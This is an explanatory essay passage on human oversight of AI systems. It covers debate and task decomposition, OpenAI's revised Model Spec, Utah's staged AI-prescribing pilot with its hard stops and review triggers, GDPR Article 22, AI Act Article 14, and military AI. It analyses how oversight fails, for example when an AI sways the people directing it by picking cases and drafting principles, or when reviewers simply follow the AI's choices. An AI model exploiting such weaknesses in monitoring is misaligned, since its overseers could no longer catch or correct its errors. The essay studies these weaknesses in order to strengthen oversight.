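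Suppose a group tells the benefits agency's AI that deadlines should be the same for everyone. The AI shows them that this rule would deny benefits to a man who missed his deadline because he was in hospital. They add an exception for illness, and the AI asks whether it also covers a woman whose child was in hospital. This approach uses people's judgment well because most people find such cases easier to judge than to foresee.

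The procedure also lets the AI influence the people who are supposed to direct it, because the AI picks the situations and writes the draft. The group could reduce this influence by writing some of the situations themselves. The agency could then give the finished principles to a second group and ask them what the AI should do in twenty new cases. If their answers differed widely, the principles would leave those choices to whoever trains the AI.

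This is a particular risk with broad principles, which some companies now prefer. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover (OpenAI, 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

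Detailed rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw, so OpenAI has a good reason for the change. But a broad value like "care" could justify either telling a worried user the truth at once or waiting until they ask, so people have to put more of their effort into checking how a model applies such values. OpenAI also sets the firm boundaries, so users' authority to say what they want from a model applies only within limits they did not choose.

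### What debate and decomposition ask of people

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge work that is too difficult for them, but each method still relies on some human ability. Suppose an AI uses a chain of 1,000 calculations to argue that a bridge design is safe. In a debate, a second AI argues that the design is unsafe and must identify which half of the chain contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single calculation, which an engineer can check.

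The engineer does not need to understand the whole design, but she must be able to judge the last step without being swayed by a persuasive speaker. The second AI must also find the mistake and report it. Finally, the argument must break down into steps that someone can check separately. Some arguments do not, such as one about whether a town will maintain the bridge properly, which depends on many weak pieces of evidence, so no single one would settle the debate.

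*Task decomposition* splits work into parts small enough for a person to judge. It assumes that the parts are easy to judge and that somebody can tell whether they fit together. Two medicines may each be safe for a patient but dangerous in combination, and a reviewer who sees only one prescription at a time will approve both. Small errors in judging the parts also add up as the number of parts grows.

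If an AI splits up the question, it can pass on its own mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, people got much worse at catching Gemini's errors when Gemini had split up the questions and partly answered them. An organisation can test either method on problems with known answers by having the AI argue for a wrong answer or hide a flaw in one of the parts. If people do no better with the method than without it, they are no longer contributing the ability the method relies on.

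### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how far doctors can withdraw from routine prescribing. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched an app there that can issue first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and scan their face, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. The AI has to stop or hand over to a doctor when, for example, the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls these limits hard stops.

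Doctors review less in each stage. The limits on patient numbers and the minimum lengths come from the company's own account, in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One doctor checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
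| 3 | No figure given | A sample of at least 10% each month, plus cases with side effects, escalations or disagreements |

To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops or serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot.

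Doctors who see the AI's choice before making their own may approve it because it looks reasonable, even if it is wrong. The first stage can check for this because two doctors review every case. If two doctors would pick the same treatment only 85% of the time without seeing the AI's choice, but both agree with the AI 96% of the time after seeing it, they are probably following it.

The early stages are also too small to show much about safety. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%. If 600 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 1 in 200. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but not for heart drugs.

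The state has already tightened one such rule. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic could move to lighter review of its AI's refills after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. The change makes sense because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence of how the AI will handle another.

Doctronic's pilot also started an argument about who should judge the evidence. The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026 (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*), in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and invited the board to look at the data as it came in (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board now has a working group that comments on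 new proposals.

### What should bring the doctors back

The company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and full review by a doctor of Nolla's prescriptions then automatically resumes. The state can also end a pilot at any time. But the AI's choices might slowly get worse without causing any of these events, and the state's published list of automatic triggers does not include a fall in agreement.

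The state could use a numerical rule to decide when to restore full review. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage, and a doctor chooses a treatment for 100 of these patients, picked at random, without seeing the AI's choice. If the two normally disagree 5% of the time, they will disagree on about 5 patients a month. The state could restore full review whenever the monthly number reaches 10. If the underlying rate were still 5%, this would happen by chance in just under 3% of months, or about once every three years. If the rate doubled to 10%, the rule would trigger full review within one month 55% of the time and within three months 91% of the time.

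A false alarm would mean only some weeks of extra work, during which the state could find out whether the AI had got worse, the doctors had, or the medical guidelines had changed. With only 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would be 20 cases, far too few to notice a decline quickly, so the state should set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

A single missed hard stop should restore full review, because the AI is supposed to follow these limits without exception. The state could test whether it does by using invented patients, such as one who mentions halfway through a message that she is breastfeeding. The reviewing doctors also need to be tested, using prescriptions with planted faults. If they approved these, their agreement with the AI in the earlier stages would be poor evidence that loosening the review was safe.

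Every prescription goes out under a doctor's licence, yet in the third stage that doctor may never have looked at most of them. The doctor could therefore be blamed for a system the company controls. To partly guard against this, Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, and the state requires companies to have insurance or funds that cover harm from the AI. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point without giving a reason, so their access to one doesn't depend on how well the AI performs.

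### What laws on human oversight presume

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result.

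Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The rationale for Article 22 is mainly that the person affected has standing to challenge the decision, and may also have facts that the machine lacks. This doesn't require the official who hears them to be better than AI at assessing loans, so Article 22 would still make sense if AI became much better at this.

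Article 14 of the AI Act relies more on skill, because it calls for overseers who understand a system's limits and can interpret its output. It will apply to one large group of high-risk systems from December 2027. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes an analysis by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who groups the article's requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. If no overseer can recognise an AI's errors, staff with authority and good working conditions might still not know when to override it. The power to stop the system would still be useful if a complaint or a test, for example, alerted them to a problem.

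The United States and China have reportedly reached an understanding on military AI. After their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

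The understanding seems to be based on the view that a person should answer for a decision to kill, which is a matter of standing. It may also be based on the assumption that people would recognise a false alarm. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching on a system that chooses targets for a week. An officer with eight seconds to approve a strike is also involved, but has little chance to notice that the target is a school bus. A useful agreement would have to specify which decisions need a person and how much time and information that person must have. Each country would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

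### Competition and volume

The main objection to all these designs is that competition will push companies to drop them. A lender that reviews its AI's decisions will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it will cut the reviews or lose customers. Each reviewer will also have to approve more decisions as AI makes more of them. McClune's *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) argues that AI systems penalise the person who overrides them, even though the AI Act requires such a person. She cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

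Volume is less of a problem when a fault repeats. Suppose an AI mishandles every claim from people who have recently changed their name, and these make up 1% of all claims. A monthly random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one, whether the AI decides 10,000 claims a month or 10 million. A reviewer who catches the fault in 37% of affected claims has a 52% chance of finding it at least once in a month and an 89% chance within three. The agency can then correct the cause and look for everyone it affected, but only if somebody investigates the cause instead of just fixing the one claim. Sampling also works badly for rare faults, since one that affects 1 claim in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

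Laws can change which practices give companies a competitive advantage. If every lender has to hear appeals, none gains an advantage by refusing. If companies have to pay for the harm their AI causes, as in Utah, reviews that prevent expensive mistakes save them money. Insurers might demand evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes before they cover an AI, as they ask for fire alarms before they insure a warehouse. But companies will still underinvest in preventing harm that victims never discover, or that is too large for any company to pay for.

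These replies are weakest where a single fault does irreversible harm and no common authority can bind the competitors. Investigating the cause afterwards cannot undo the harm to people in a school bus. A person's judgement can shape such a decision only if the system waits for it, and an army will be reluctant to make its system wait if it expects its enemy not to. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, which may need limits on what they can do before deployment. People would then use their authority earlier, by deciding which actions to rule out.
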